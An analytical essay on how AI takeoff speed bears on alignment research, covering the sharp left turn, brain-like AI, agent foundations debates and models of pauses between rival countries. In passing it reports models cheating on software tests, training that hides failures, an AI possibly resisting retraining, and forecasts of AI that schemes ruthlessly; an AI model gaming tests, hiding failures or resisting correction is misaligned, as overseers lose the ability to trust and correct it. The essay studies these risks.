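Christiano has long argued that alignment researchers should work on AI built by known methods, which he calls prosaic AI. He thinks companies might reach AGI by scaling up and refining current techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Researchers can study those techniques now and test their proposals on them, instead of guessing what a future AI will look like. Even if AGI needs some new ideas, it will probably contain large networks that learn from data or by trial and error, so part of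 the work would still apply. If nobody can work out how to align even prosaic AI, people would want to know that early, because it would be a strong reason not to build it.

Some evidence suggests that findings carry over between systems of the same kind. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods on a small model that also worked on larger ones. But nobody showed that the larger models were more agentic, and agency is the relevant difference between today's systems and near-ideal agents. Christiano's case gives researchers a good reason to study current systems, but they can't infer from it how long their results will hold.

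### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects findings from today's systems to stop holding when failure would be most dangerous. In what he calls the sharp left turn, an AI's abilities begin to generalize far beyond its training, but whatever made it well behaved does not generalize with them. An AI that had seemed aligned would then turn out not to be, just as it became much more capable.

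He expects this because nothing corrects an AI's goals the way evidence corrects its beliefs. An AI with a false belief about chemistry has a reason to change its mind when its experiments fail, but an AI with a slightly wrong goal just gets better at pursuing it. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced an intelligence that also works for farming, physics and spaceflight. But it did not produce a lasting desire to have as many descendants as possible, and many people use contraception.

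The analogy with evolution leaves out two important differences. Developers can inspect a model and retrain it, at least as long as it doesn't resist, whereas evolution involved no one who could inspect human brains or retrain people when contraception appeared. Language models also learn what people want from the same text that makes them capable, so a better model usually understands instructions better. Soares can answer the second point, since an AI may understand what people want and still not want it. The first is harder to dismiss, but the ability to inspect and retrain a model helps only if developers notice the problem in time.

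The sharp left turn is the claim that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, which doesn't require a fast takeoff. Capabilities could grow slowly for ten years, and alignment could still fail to keep up in the eleventh.

### Why the cause of a fast takeoff matters

Most of the fast-takeoff forecasts discussed so far assume that today's models, or models developed from them, will automate AI research. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, also expects a fast takeoff, but from a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that this new kind of AI will suddenly overtake them.

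He explains the difference with a rough formula from Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Progress becomes ten times as fast if effort grows a hundredfold while improvement gets ten times harder, or if effort stays the same and improvement gets ten times easier. People who expect language models to improve themselves have the first case in mind, and Byrnes has the second. Byrnes says *AI 2027* implies that getting from AI that looks irrelevant to AGI all the way to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research. For the new kind of AI he has in mind, he guesses it would take between 0 and 30 person-years from the point where the AI first does something impressive.

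Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet this one design let people invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He thinks that once someone finds it, AI built on it could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, possibly within a single training run. He also guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about as much hardware as one gaming computer.

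These two fast takeoffs have very different consequences for experiments on current models. If language models automate their own improvement, the decisive systems come after a long series of redesigns. A company might finish the series in a year, but each system would resemble the one before, and researchers could check at each stage whether a safety method still worked. If a new kind of AI replaces language models, there is no such series between current models and the decisive systems.

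Byrnes gives reasons to expect little carry-over in that case. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, much as AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started from scratch and surpassed human skill. If current models behave well partly because they imitate people, methods that rely on this may not work on a brain-like AI. Such an AI would also keep learning while in use, so it might figure out something that it didn't understand during a safety test. The test result might then not apply even to the same system a month later. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that without a conceptual breakthrough this kind of AI would scheme and ruthlessly pursue its goals, with no concern for whether people live or die.

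A new kind of AI could also arrive after a slow takeoff. Experimenters would have had years to learn about language models, but an unrelated system could still determine the outcome. This wouldn't necessarily be a reason to study ideal agents instead, because a brain-like AI need not resemble AIXI. Byrnes studies brains because they are the best available evidence about the AI he expects.

It is very uncertain whether Byrnes is right. One objection is that if such a profitable algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but says that people could have invented wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin much earlier. These examples are not very convincing, because AI research receives billions of dollars a year and work on suitcases did not. His better reply is that some problems stay unsolved because they are hard, even if the solution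 is simple in hindsight, and that we know this one has a solution because brains use one.

Progress in language models is also weak evidence against Byrnes's view. On his view, they might keep getting better at some things and always lack other crucial abilities, so almost any benchmark result is compatible with it. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, in an update of June 2026, compares language models to chess programs. Each version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but no chess program will ever take over the world. A more informative test would be whether language models can carry out large, open-ended projects without people stepping in. Byrnes's example in 2025 was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of revenue a year.

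Language models might also find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to remain research tools, like search engines and programming software. He isn't sure it would matter to him if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after the new AI exists. But whether he is right affects which research is worth doing. If language models design and align their replacement, experiments that make them trustworthy are valuable even if none of the findings apply directly to the replacement. METR's findings at Anthropic also make it harder to see these models as ordinary software tools.

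### Small steps, large steps and repair

When the decisive systems do descend from current ones, many small steps may be safer than a few large ones. A simple model shows when they are. In the earlier example with four-month generations, the three-year period had room for nine generations of AI and the fifteen-month period for about three. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety method has a 95% chance of still working after each of the nine small steps. The chance that it still works after all nine is then 0.95⁹, or 63%.

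Each of the three large steps covers the same distance as three small ones, so the method has a 0.95³, or 85.7%, chance of surviving it. The chance that it survives all three is also 63%. Dividing the same distance into more steps doesn't by itself change the method's overall chance of survival.

This changes if people can notice that a method has failed and fix it before the next step. Let *c* be the chance that the method carries over at each step, *ρ* the share of failures that people repair, and *n* the number of steps. The chance of reaching the end with a working method is

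$$P=\bigl[1-(1-c)(1-\rho)\bigr]^n$$

| Share of failures repaired | Nine small steps | Three large steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 76% | 76% |
| 80% | 91% | 92% |

For any given repair rate, the number of steps hardly matters. A slow takeoff helps in this model only if it lets people detect and repair more failures. If they repair 80% of failures after small steps but only 40% after large ones, the chance of success is 91% with small steps and 76% with large ones.

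People will probably repair more failures if AI improves in small steps. A failure in a slightly stronger model is less likely to be catastrophic, so people are more likely to survive it and learn from it. They can also get help from the previous model, which they have already tested and which is nearly as capable. But a longer takeoff does not guarantee more repairs, because a company could spend the extra time selling its models rather than studying them.

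*Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes Collier's criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier argues that if AI progress is continuous, even if relatively fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". In the model, another attempt is useful only if people can see that the last one failed and can still try again.

The model also assumes that every small step is equally risky, which Soares denies. Suppose instead that a method has a 99% chance of surviving each of eight steps and a 68.3% chance of surviving the other. Without repair, the overall chance is still 63%. If people repair 80% of failures in the eight easy steps but none in the hard one, it rises only to 67%. A sharp left turn could therefore cancel most of the benefit of a slow takeoff, even if developers were careful and competent at every other step.

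### Problems that training hides

Shlegeris expects alignment problems to show up in weaker systems if takeoff is slow. A reader of his post accepted this but doubted that it would make the danger more obvious, because companies would train their systems to hide the problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to get better ratings. This rewards the model for avoiding behaviour that people recognize as bad, which is slightly different from avoiding all bad behaviour. Companies' economic incentive is mainly to fix the problems their customers notice, so the systems that look most successful could be the ones whose problems are best hidden.

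This objection is about the repair rate. Suppose training hides half of all failures and people still repair the same share of the visible ones. The repair rate then falls from 80% to 40% for small steps and from 40% to 20% for large ones. The chance of success falls to 76% for small steps and 70% for large ones, so the advantage of small steps shrinks from about 15 percentage points to 6 or 7. If training hid every failure, the advantage would disappear.

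The reply was that people who use a somewhat misaligned system every day tend to notice the misalignment. For example, most machine learning researchers agree, largely from their own experience, that Facebook's newsfeed optimized for clicks in a way that made people unhappy. Small catastrophes would make the danger even more obvious. Some people had also become more worried about AI after seeing models do impressive things, even though they had never claimed such things were impossible.

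The reader thought the Facebook example supported the objection. Users complained about clicks, so Facebook changed its measure of success. An echo chamber is harder to see because each person's own feed looks fine to them, and people noticed echo chambers mainly by seeing their effect on others. The worst problems would be those that nobody noticed or traced back to the newsfeed. Fixing the visible problems could even create hidden ones. In the reader's example, Facebook tried to reduce misinformation by promoting official sources, whose mistakes are harder to detect because so many other sources repeat them.

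Since then, people have found many serious problems despite training, from cheating on software tests to the attack on Hugging Face. This supports the reply, because it shows that training does not hide every problem. It is much weaker evidence about the share of problems that training hides, since undiscovered ones can't be counted. Planting known flaws, as in the test proposed earlier for automated researchers, would give a better estimate of that share.

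People may learn little of lasting use even from a visible problem. Another reader imagined a company that develops a self-driving car in a simulator. Whenever the car exploits a flaw in how the engineers score it, they add a patch, and after 1,001 patches it drives reasonably well most of the time. One patch gives the car a slight preference for looking at street signs, which does not help align an AGI. In the model, this company would have a high repair rate, but only because the model treats every repair as equally durable as the original method. Repairs help with the next step only if they address the cause of a failure.

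### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

Theoretical results describe a limit that no real machine reaches. The result about the $5 and $10 bills, for example, applies only to an agent that chooses by searching for proofs about its own choices, which language models do not do. But the question behind it, how an agent should think about actions it will not take, applies to any system that plans. The questions theorists ask may therefore carry over to today's systems even if their theorems do not.

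Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is sceptical of agent foundations, thinks much of its appeal comes from an attitude he calls "realism about rationality", which treats intelligence as more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. To a realist about rationality, it seems natural that there is an ideal way to make decisions, or that contradictory preferences are bad even if they never cause any trouble.

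Ngo later explained more clearly that the disagreement is mainly over how much people can learn about the AIs they are worried about by studying the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He compares intelligence to evolutionary fitness, for which he thinks the limiting case is not even coherent. A biologist who tried to discover evolution by studying organisms with infinite lifespans and infinitely many children would probably not get far. He thinks researchers should first study how intelligence works in real systems, which might lead to a good theory.

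Demski, one of the main researchers in agent foundations, replied that he also thinks rationality is more like fitness than momentum. He doesn't think this counts against his research, because biologists benefit from a theory of evolution. He also denied that the field only studies perfect agents. One of its best-known results, logical induction, describes how a reasoner with limited computation can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or disproved them. He described the approach as starting with idealized rationality and adapting it to real-world limits. Ngo doubted that this would work if the starting point made no sense. Demski answered that probability theory started from simple gambling games and is now very useful to statisticians.

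Demski's example shows that an idealized theory can be useful, but it doesn't show that very capable AI will resemble the ideal. Another contributor to the debate pointed out that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. For example, the simplest way to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and the methods that take about *n*^2.8 or *n*^2.4 are much harder to understand. If intelligence is similar, an AI could come closer to the ideal in what it achieves while becoming messier inside. Theory might then still predict what the AI would do, but it would help much less in explaining how the AI works or in changing it.

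### How many layers a theory can support

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objects that even a useful theory may be too imprecise for the job. Engineers can build complicated things in layers only because each layer is reliable enough to support the next. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python, for example, doesn't have to think about the underlying machine code, because the result is practically always right. An imprecise theory can support conclusions about things directly related to it, as evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but it can't support several more layers built on those conclusions.

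Errors can compound across layers of inference. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a theory is right 80% of the time when people apply it directly, and each further layer is equally reliable, its conclusions are right 64% of the time after two layers in total and 51% after three. At 99% per layer, they are right 97% of the time after three.

*Something like realism about rationality* lists the premises of Shah's argument. Shah thinks it is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build anything two or more levels above it. Real AGI would be at least two levels above the theories MIRI works on, because those theories would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AGI. Shah also expects those theories to always be imprecise. He held these views only weakly.

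One answer is that layers can tolerate errors below them. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail because engineers designed the layers above to allow for this, which they can only do if they know roughly how often transistors fail. David Manheim makes a similar point in the discussion under *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020). He argues that any theory loses predictive power when people apply it at another level, and that a precise theory is better because people can work out how much it loses. Economists know that the assumption that people are rational is wrong, but they find it more useful than many more realistic theories of behaviour because they can at least begin to estimate how wrong it is.

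Ideal-agent theory could be more useful if its theorems allowed for small departures from the ideal. Even the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested sometimes had circular preferences, so a theorem that assumes perfectly transitive preferences doesn't strictly apply to any current model. Theorists could instead try to prove how much an agent's behaviour could deviate from the ideal if, for example, 1% of its preferences were circular. Experimenters could then measure the percentage in real models and use the theorem to work out how much it matters.

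According to AI Impacts, Shah has less faith than MIRI in precise formalizations of intelligence and in proofs that an AI is safe, and more faith in researchers fixing problems as they come up. This is reasonable if most failures are visible and developers have time to fix them. If training hides many failures, his confidence is harder to justify, but that wouldn't make the formalizations any more precise.

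### Four cases for agent foundations

Much of the debate is confusing because people have different ideas of what agent foundations is supposed to achieve. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four cases for MIRI's agent foundations research on "highly reliable agent designs", which covers decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical claims, and agents that are part of the world they act on.

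The most modest case is incidental utility: the research teaches people something useful about safety, whether or not it is more important than other work. Wei Dai, for instance, has argued that decision theory helps people understand what could go wrong if an AI makes decisions in a flawed way. Dai has also given the main objection, that the research might make AI more capable and leave less time for alignment, and he stopped working on decision theory partly for that reason. Takeoff speed has little effect on this case, because knowing about a possible failure is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

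The other three cases are much more ambitious. Their conclusion is that agent foundations is the most important kind of alignment research and that people can't align very capable AI without it.

Deconfusion is the hope that people will become less confused about concepts such as agency. Rice and Manheim report that a popular comparison at MIRI likens aligning AI without this understanding to trying to fly to the Moon without inventing calculus. The case for deconfusion doesn't need a precise theory. Yudkowsky expects the useful ideas to be simple enough to fit in three paragraphs, and writes that the "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later".

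Ngo replies that experiments on machine learning and work in cognitive psychology can also make people less confused. Shah thinks most of this research is still too far removed from the AI that companies will build, except for ideas that are directly about AGI, such as understanding what is wrong with the claim that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. Such an idea takes hardly any further inference to apply, and it covers loosely agentic systems as well as near-ideal ones. The usefulness of deconfusion therefore depends only partly on takeoff speed. A clearer concept can help whether takeoff is fast or slow, but someone has to turn it into a method, and a fast takeoff leaves less time for that.

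The argument from precise specification is that researchers could find a theory exact enough to let them build an agent from the ground up and understand how it works. Only one such agent has to exist, and it need not use current methods. Demski expects this to be possible at some point. Critics doubt that good reasoning is tidy enough for such a theory, or that the theory would help. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems, and suspected that designs derived from the theory would take too many resources to use. Rice and Manheim note that his criticism implies the work will be irrelevant if someone builds AGI before it succeeds.

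This case depends most on timing, because the theory has to be ready before the decisive systems are. Whether it is ready depends on when takeoff begins as well as how long it lasts. A slow takeoff gives theorists more time, but it also gives companies more years to build everything on existing methods, and theorists would then have to persuade them to start again.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical alignment theory, describes less demanding versions under riceissa's post. The best outcome would be a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or very strong evidence that the algorithm meets the definition. If that takes too long, researchers could prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and argue that a practical one resembles it closely enough. Failing that, they could rigorously model every way alignment could fail and use the models to argue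 informally that a particular algorithm avoids these failures. Kosoy would use the best version available by the time competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. Shah is more optimistic about these plans because they concern the AI that people eventually build and so need fewer layers of inference.

The most ambitious case is prediction, which requires a theory that could roughly predict what any agent will do, including one that nobody understands. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, says he is mainly working towards such a theory and expects it to be achievable. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubts that anyone could have one while AGI is still new. Kosoy thinks the goal is too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable, and expects that researchers would need to restrict the agent's design.

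If Wentworth succeeded, the same theory would work for language models, their more agentic descendants, and a brain-like AI that replaced them. Findings would then carry over, and takeoff speed would affect only the deadline. But Kosoy thinks a theory must be limited to agents of a restricted design. Such a theory would be useful only if the decisive systems had that design, so researchers would again have to guess what kind of AI to prepare for.

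## Whether theory and experiments can be finished in time, and by whom

A fast takeoff makes a theory of ideal agents more necessary, because people get few chances to learn from experiments on advanced systems. But it also leaves less time to finish the theory and turn it into something a company can use. Which of these effects matters more depends on when takeoff begins as well as how long it lasts.

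### Four combinations of onset and speed

The table is based on a hypothetical theory project that would take 12 years at today's pace. An early takeoff begins in one year and a late one in 15. A fast takeoff lasts 15 months and a slow one ten years, as in the earlier examples. The last column shows how much faster theorists would have to work during takeoff to finish before it ends.

| Takeoff | Time before it | Time during it | Speed-up theorists need |
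|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 1 year | 15 months | 8.8 times |
| Early and slow | 1 year | 10 years | 1.1 times |
| Late and fast | 15 years | 15 months | None |
| Late and slow | 15 years | 10 years | None |

Theorists can use the years before takeoff as well as the years during it. Experimenters do best if takeoff is slow, whenever it begins, because they need advanced systems to study. A late takeoff gives them many more years with weak systems but no extra time with advanced ones.

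The argument that a fast takeoff favours theory therefore works well only if takeoff is also late. That could happen if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI and nobody finds the algorithm for another fifteen years. If takeoff is early and fast, experimenters have little time with advanced systems, but theorists are also unlikely to finish in time.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect something close to an early and fast takeoff. Their median forecasts for the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI range from 9 to 18 months (Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). But their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even people confident about an early start have to allow for a slow takeoff.

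### Who does the research

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris argues that takeoff speed also affects who does alignment research. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, when he wrote, so people who already worry about catastrophe do most of the work. They can treat alignment like any other technical problem and just try to solve it.

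In a slow takeoff, companies assign their own researchers to the problems of weaker systems. These researchers will greatly outnumber the people who worry about catastrophe today, but they may be less cautious or plan less far ahead. Shlegeris thinks that people worried about catastrophe should look for the problems that industry will neglect, which requires predicting which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when.

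Shlegeris had come to think that companies would adopt several well-known alignment proposals anyway, at least in simple versions. One is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. A third is Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which people use current AI to help train its successor. A company that uses a model to answer questions all day will naturally ask it to help evaluate the next one. Shlegeris's slogan, which he admitted was slightly exaggerated, was "IDA is futurism, not a proposal". He still wasn't sure that companies would take these methods as far as they can go.

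Companies have since met many alignment problems in ordinary products. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on software tests was both a commercial problem and a safety problem. In this respect, the world already looks like Shlegeris's slow takeoff. The rest of the takeoff could still be fast, and companies may neglect problems that training hides. The division between industry and worried people is also less clear than he suggests, since Leike worked at OpenAI when he proposed using AI for alignment research. What a company neglects depends partly on how many such people it employs and how much influence they have.

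### Research that takes years however many people join

One reader replied that trying to solve the technical problem directly would be valuable even if a slow takeoff were certain. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, the research will finish too late no matter how large *N* is. Most of the researchers may join during takeoff, but more people don't always make research faster, because some steps have to be done in sequence.

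Some results are also more useful if they come early. If someone proved that AGI built by current methods could never be safe, the only option would be a worldwide ban on building it. People would much rather know that now than in five years, even if takeoff were slow.

A solution also has to spread to everyone with a supercomputer. The reader pointed out that scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Someone else answered that bias in machine learning had become a consensus issue in about five years. The reader thought this set too low a standard, because agreeing that a problem matters is much easier than establishing practices that everyone follows and the law requires, as bridge builders have. The reader granted that mathematicians often accept a new proof within months, which is encouraging for theorists. But people could accept a theorem about ideal agents and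 still disagree for years about whether it applies to the AI that companies are building.

The 12-year project shows how much this matters. Let four of its years consist of steps that nobody can hurry, such as waiting for one idea before starting on the next, or persuading companies to adopt the result. If theorists do the other eight years of work *m* times as fast, the number of years the project takes is

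$$4+\frac{8}{m}$$

Speeding up the theory work tenfold reduces the total to 4.8 years, and no speed-up can reduce it below 4. An early and fast takeoff leaves only 2.25 years, so the project fails however much help the theorists get. An early and slow takeoff leaves 11 years, so a small speed-up is enough to finish in time.

### Whether theory can come before the systems

A late takeoff helps theorists only if they can make good progress before the systems they theorize about exist. People discussing the post *Why I funded PIBBSS* disagreed about this in 2024. In the post, Ryan Kidd explained his donation to PIBBSS, an organization that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Lucas Teixeira, one of its leaders, preferred research with quick feedback from current models to the usual approach of agent foundations, which goes from philosophy to mathematics and only then to engineering.

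Adam Scholl doubted that the history of science supported Teixeira. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot (who founded thermodynamics) or Shannon (who founded information theory) saying that their work depended much on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from contact with the industrial advances around them.

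Both sides can cite Carnot. He studied an ideal engine that nobody could build, much as agent foundations studies ideal agents. But he published his theory in 1824, after people had been using steam engines for more than a century. If a theory of agents also has to wait until agents exist, fifteen years before takeoff would produce much less than fifteen years' worth of progress.

Nora, a co-founder of the organization, also described theoretical projects that had seemed compelling but led nowhere because nothing forced the theorists to make their ideas testable. She was still optimistic about theory, but thought that theorists without feedback from testing struggle to know what to work on next or whether they are making progress.

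### Whether anyone would use the theory

In another exchange under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a commenter named James wrote that all the prominent approaches to alignment rely heavily on a slow takeoff, because it would make alignment much easier. He expected companies to go ahead with the easier methods even if theorists did a lot of good work. He thought people would then probably be fine if takeoff was slow and die if it was fast.

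He could see two ways this might turn out differently. Researchers might find convincing evidence of a fast takeoff early enough for companies to pause or drop plans that depend on a slow one. Or theorists might find a method so good that companies would prefer it even in a slow takeoff. He thought both unlikely, but added that this did not mean such work had little value at the margin.

Kidd answered that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than how soon AGI would arrive and whether there would be a sharp left turn. He wasn't sure what research would be best in a fast takeoff. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two other situations. In one, a long delay in AI progress gives people time to design a highly reliable agent. In the other, people build AIs that can do alignment research, agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and have those AIs work out how to align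 it. Existing theory would then help people check what the AIs wrote.

James thought the second situation was the best argument for agent foundations. But he objected that a moratorium would suddenly give people much more time than they expected, so they could wait until it began before starting slow theoretical work. Until then, he thought they should do research that would be useful sooner.

This underestimates how long it takes to become good at theory. If people need four years to learn enough to check an AI's work, and they start when a five-year moratorium begins, they will have one year left to check it. A modest number of theorists who start early could be valuable, even if they finish none of the theory themselves. James partly accepted this. He said the value of such expertise depends on how quickly people stop being able to judge ideas that go beyond their own, which nobody knows.

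### Proving theorems and finding concepts

James also thought the value of that expertise depended on how much of the remaining work requires new concepts rather than laborious work with existing ones. AI has become very good at one kind of laborious work. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

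A checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions, but not that they describe anything people care about. For example, an AI could probably prove without difficulty that a certain agent always takes the $5, along with many similar theorems. But agent foundations still has to define what it should mean for such an agent to consider taking the $10 when it won't, and there is no theorem to prove until someone has a good definition.

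Gan had Claude derive and check the algebra for two economic models of how to slow AI development. Readers have the least reason to dispute the algebra, but they might question whether the models leave out something important, or whether numbers that nobody has measured are anywhere near right. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a similar weakness, since they did all the engineering but judged their own evidence poorly.

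If the four years that nobody can hurry are mostly a search for the right concepts, AI-written proofs will not get the 12-year project finished before an early and fast takeoff. They might shorten those years indirectly. A theorist who proposes a definition may need months to discover that it has an absurd consequence. If an AI can find the consequence in an hour, the theorist can try many more definitions. But the theorist still has to recognize that the consequence is absurd, and think of something better.

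### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, which did more than anyone to develop agent foundations, no longer treats research as its main hope. According to its January 2024 strategy statement (MIRI 2024), it focused from 2013 on agent foundations and on giving the wider alignment field a good start. Between 2017 and 2020, it moved to more engineering-heavy research. After several years of trying other options, it made policy and communications its top priority.

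The reason, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), is that the organization had become increasingly pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". MIRI continued to support some technical research. Later that year, a member of its communications team, answering questions from Effective Altruism Forum user Roko, wrote that MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before.

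MIRI's decision counts against the idea that people who expect a fast takeoff should work on theory. MIRI has long taken the danger of a fast takeoff more seriously than almost anyone, and it moved effort away from theory when it judged that time was short. This is not evidence that agent foundations is useless. An organization could believe that aligning superintelligence requires such a theory, but try to delay takeoff because it concludes that nobody will finish the theory before then.

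### Slowing development on purpose

People have some control over takeoff speed, because governments can limit the effort companies put into improving AI, and companies can agree to reduce it. One participant in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS* described takeoff speed as a feature of reality and not something people can choose, but that is fully true only of how hard AI is to improve.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for this, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan reports, Amodei argued that slower progress could give people another year or two for alignment, for understanding what happens inside models, and for testing. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had suggested four ways for the US government to slow its leading companies:

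- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- a limit on the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe that each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors as judges.

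Plan A, a more ambitious scenario by members of the same group, has the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres in the meantime.

### What safety research has to achieve during a delay

Extra time is valuable only if people use it to make AI safer. Gan models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The risk of catastrophe per month is

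$$\lambda=\bigl[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\bigr]\,e^{-S}$$

where *F* is capability and *Ḟ* is how fast it grows. The term *h(F)* is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use, and *k(F)* is the danger of each further gain in capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Every increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the risk.

The formula shows how slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. A slower company eventually makes the same gains in capability, so the total danger from those gains stays the same unless safety knowledge grows. But it uses dangerous systems for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, the slowdown Gan examines, from an 18-month takeoff to a 30-month one, would raise the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

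Gan then asks whether a regulator could make two promises at once. The first is that the risk from all companies together will never exceed about 5% a month. The second is that no advance in capability will come more than a year late, since a foreign rival might overtake a country that waited longer. Without any safety research, the most capable model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the first promise allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk 5.8 times. Even if all the compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

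That fits easily into the 30 months available, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. No policy can keep both promises if it is less than 57% as productive, but one can if it is at least 69% as productive. Gan leaves open whether any policy works between those levels. Under the policy that works at 69%, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research while its stock of computers quadruples. It can then advance at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At 69%, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in Gan's scenario at full speed. Customers would receive no service until month 30.

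Gan's model also includes research that nobody can hurry. At full speed, the company puts 5% of its compute into safety research. If it puts in all of its compute, twenty times as much, it learns only 2.7 times as fast, because half of its ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

The best time for a pause depends on how much of what people learn from early systems stays useful later. If all of it does, a year-long pause does the most good at the start. Gan also considers a case in which half of that knowledge stops being useful over the course of takeoff, while stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive. The best time to start is then about nine months in, but waiting until then reduces the final risk only from 30% to 27%, so pausing too early does little harm in this case.

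All these figures rest on guesses. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan estimated it from the project's judgment that strict regulation could reduce the 75% to 40%, and assumed that a one-year pause would have the same effect. According to Gan, Amodei believes that safety research achieves much more with current models than it used to. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether actual productivity is above 69% of Gan's estimate or below 57% of it. The model also treats safety knowledge as a single quantity, so it can show that a delay needs productive research, but not whether that research should be theory or experiments.

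### How long rivals can keep a pause

A country that pauses alone has limited time before a rival catches up. In the second model, Gan assumes that the leading country is six months ahead and that its rival would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the rival gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, about 81% at first by Gan's calculation. As the gap closes, the rival has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

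If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each could secretly continue. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development and both are back in a race. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance *p* of getting caught in time satisfies

$$p\cdot 1.0+(1-p)\cdot 3.2\le 2.5$$

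which requires *p* to be at least about 32%.

Catching a cheater in time gets harder the longer the agreement lasts, because both countries' stocks of computers keep growing while their AI does not advance. A rival that started cheating at the beginning would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it started after a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors then have less time to detect the cheating, so they have to inspect more often, which costs more. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement.

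| Assumptions | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries reduces the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%. This assumes that when one country completes its takeoff safely, it also ends the danger from the other country's AI. The assumption matters even more for longer pauses. After a 24-month pause, the probability is 7% with it and 79% without it.

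The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring rather than estimating them. They are also sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. With the much higher risks from Gan's own takeoff scenario, a country would at first rather stay behind than restart a race, so its threat to restart one would not deter cheating. An agreement could then hold only between about month 6 and month 10. The general conclusion that a mutual pause gets harder to maintain as computers accumulate seems more reliable, and it suggests that an agreement should limit computers as well as research.

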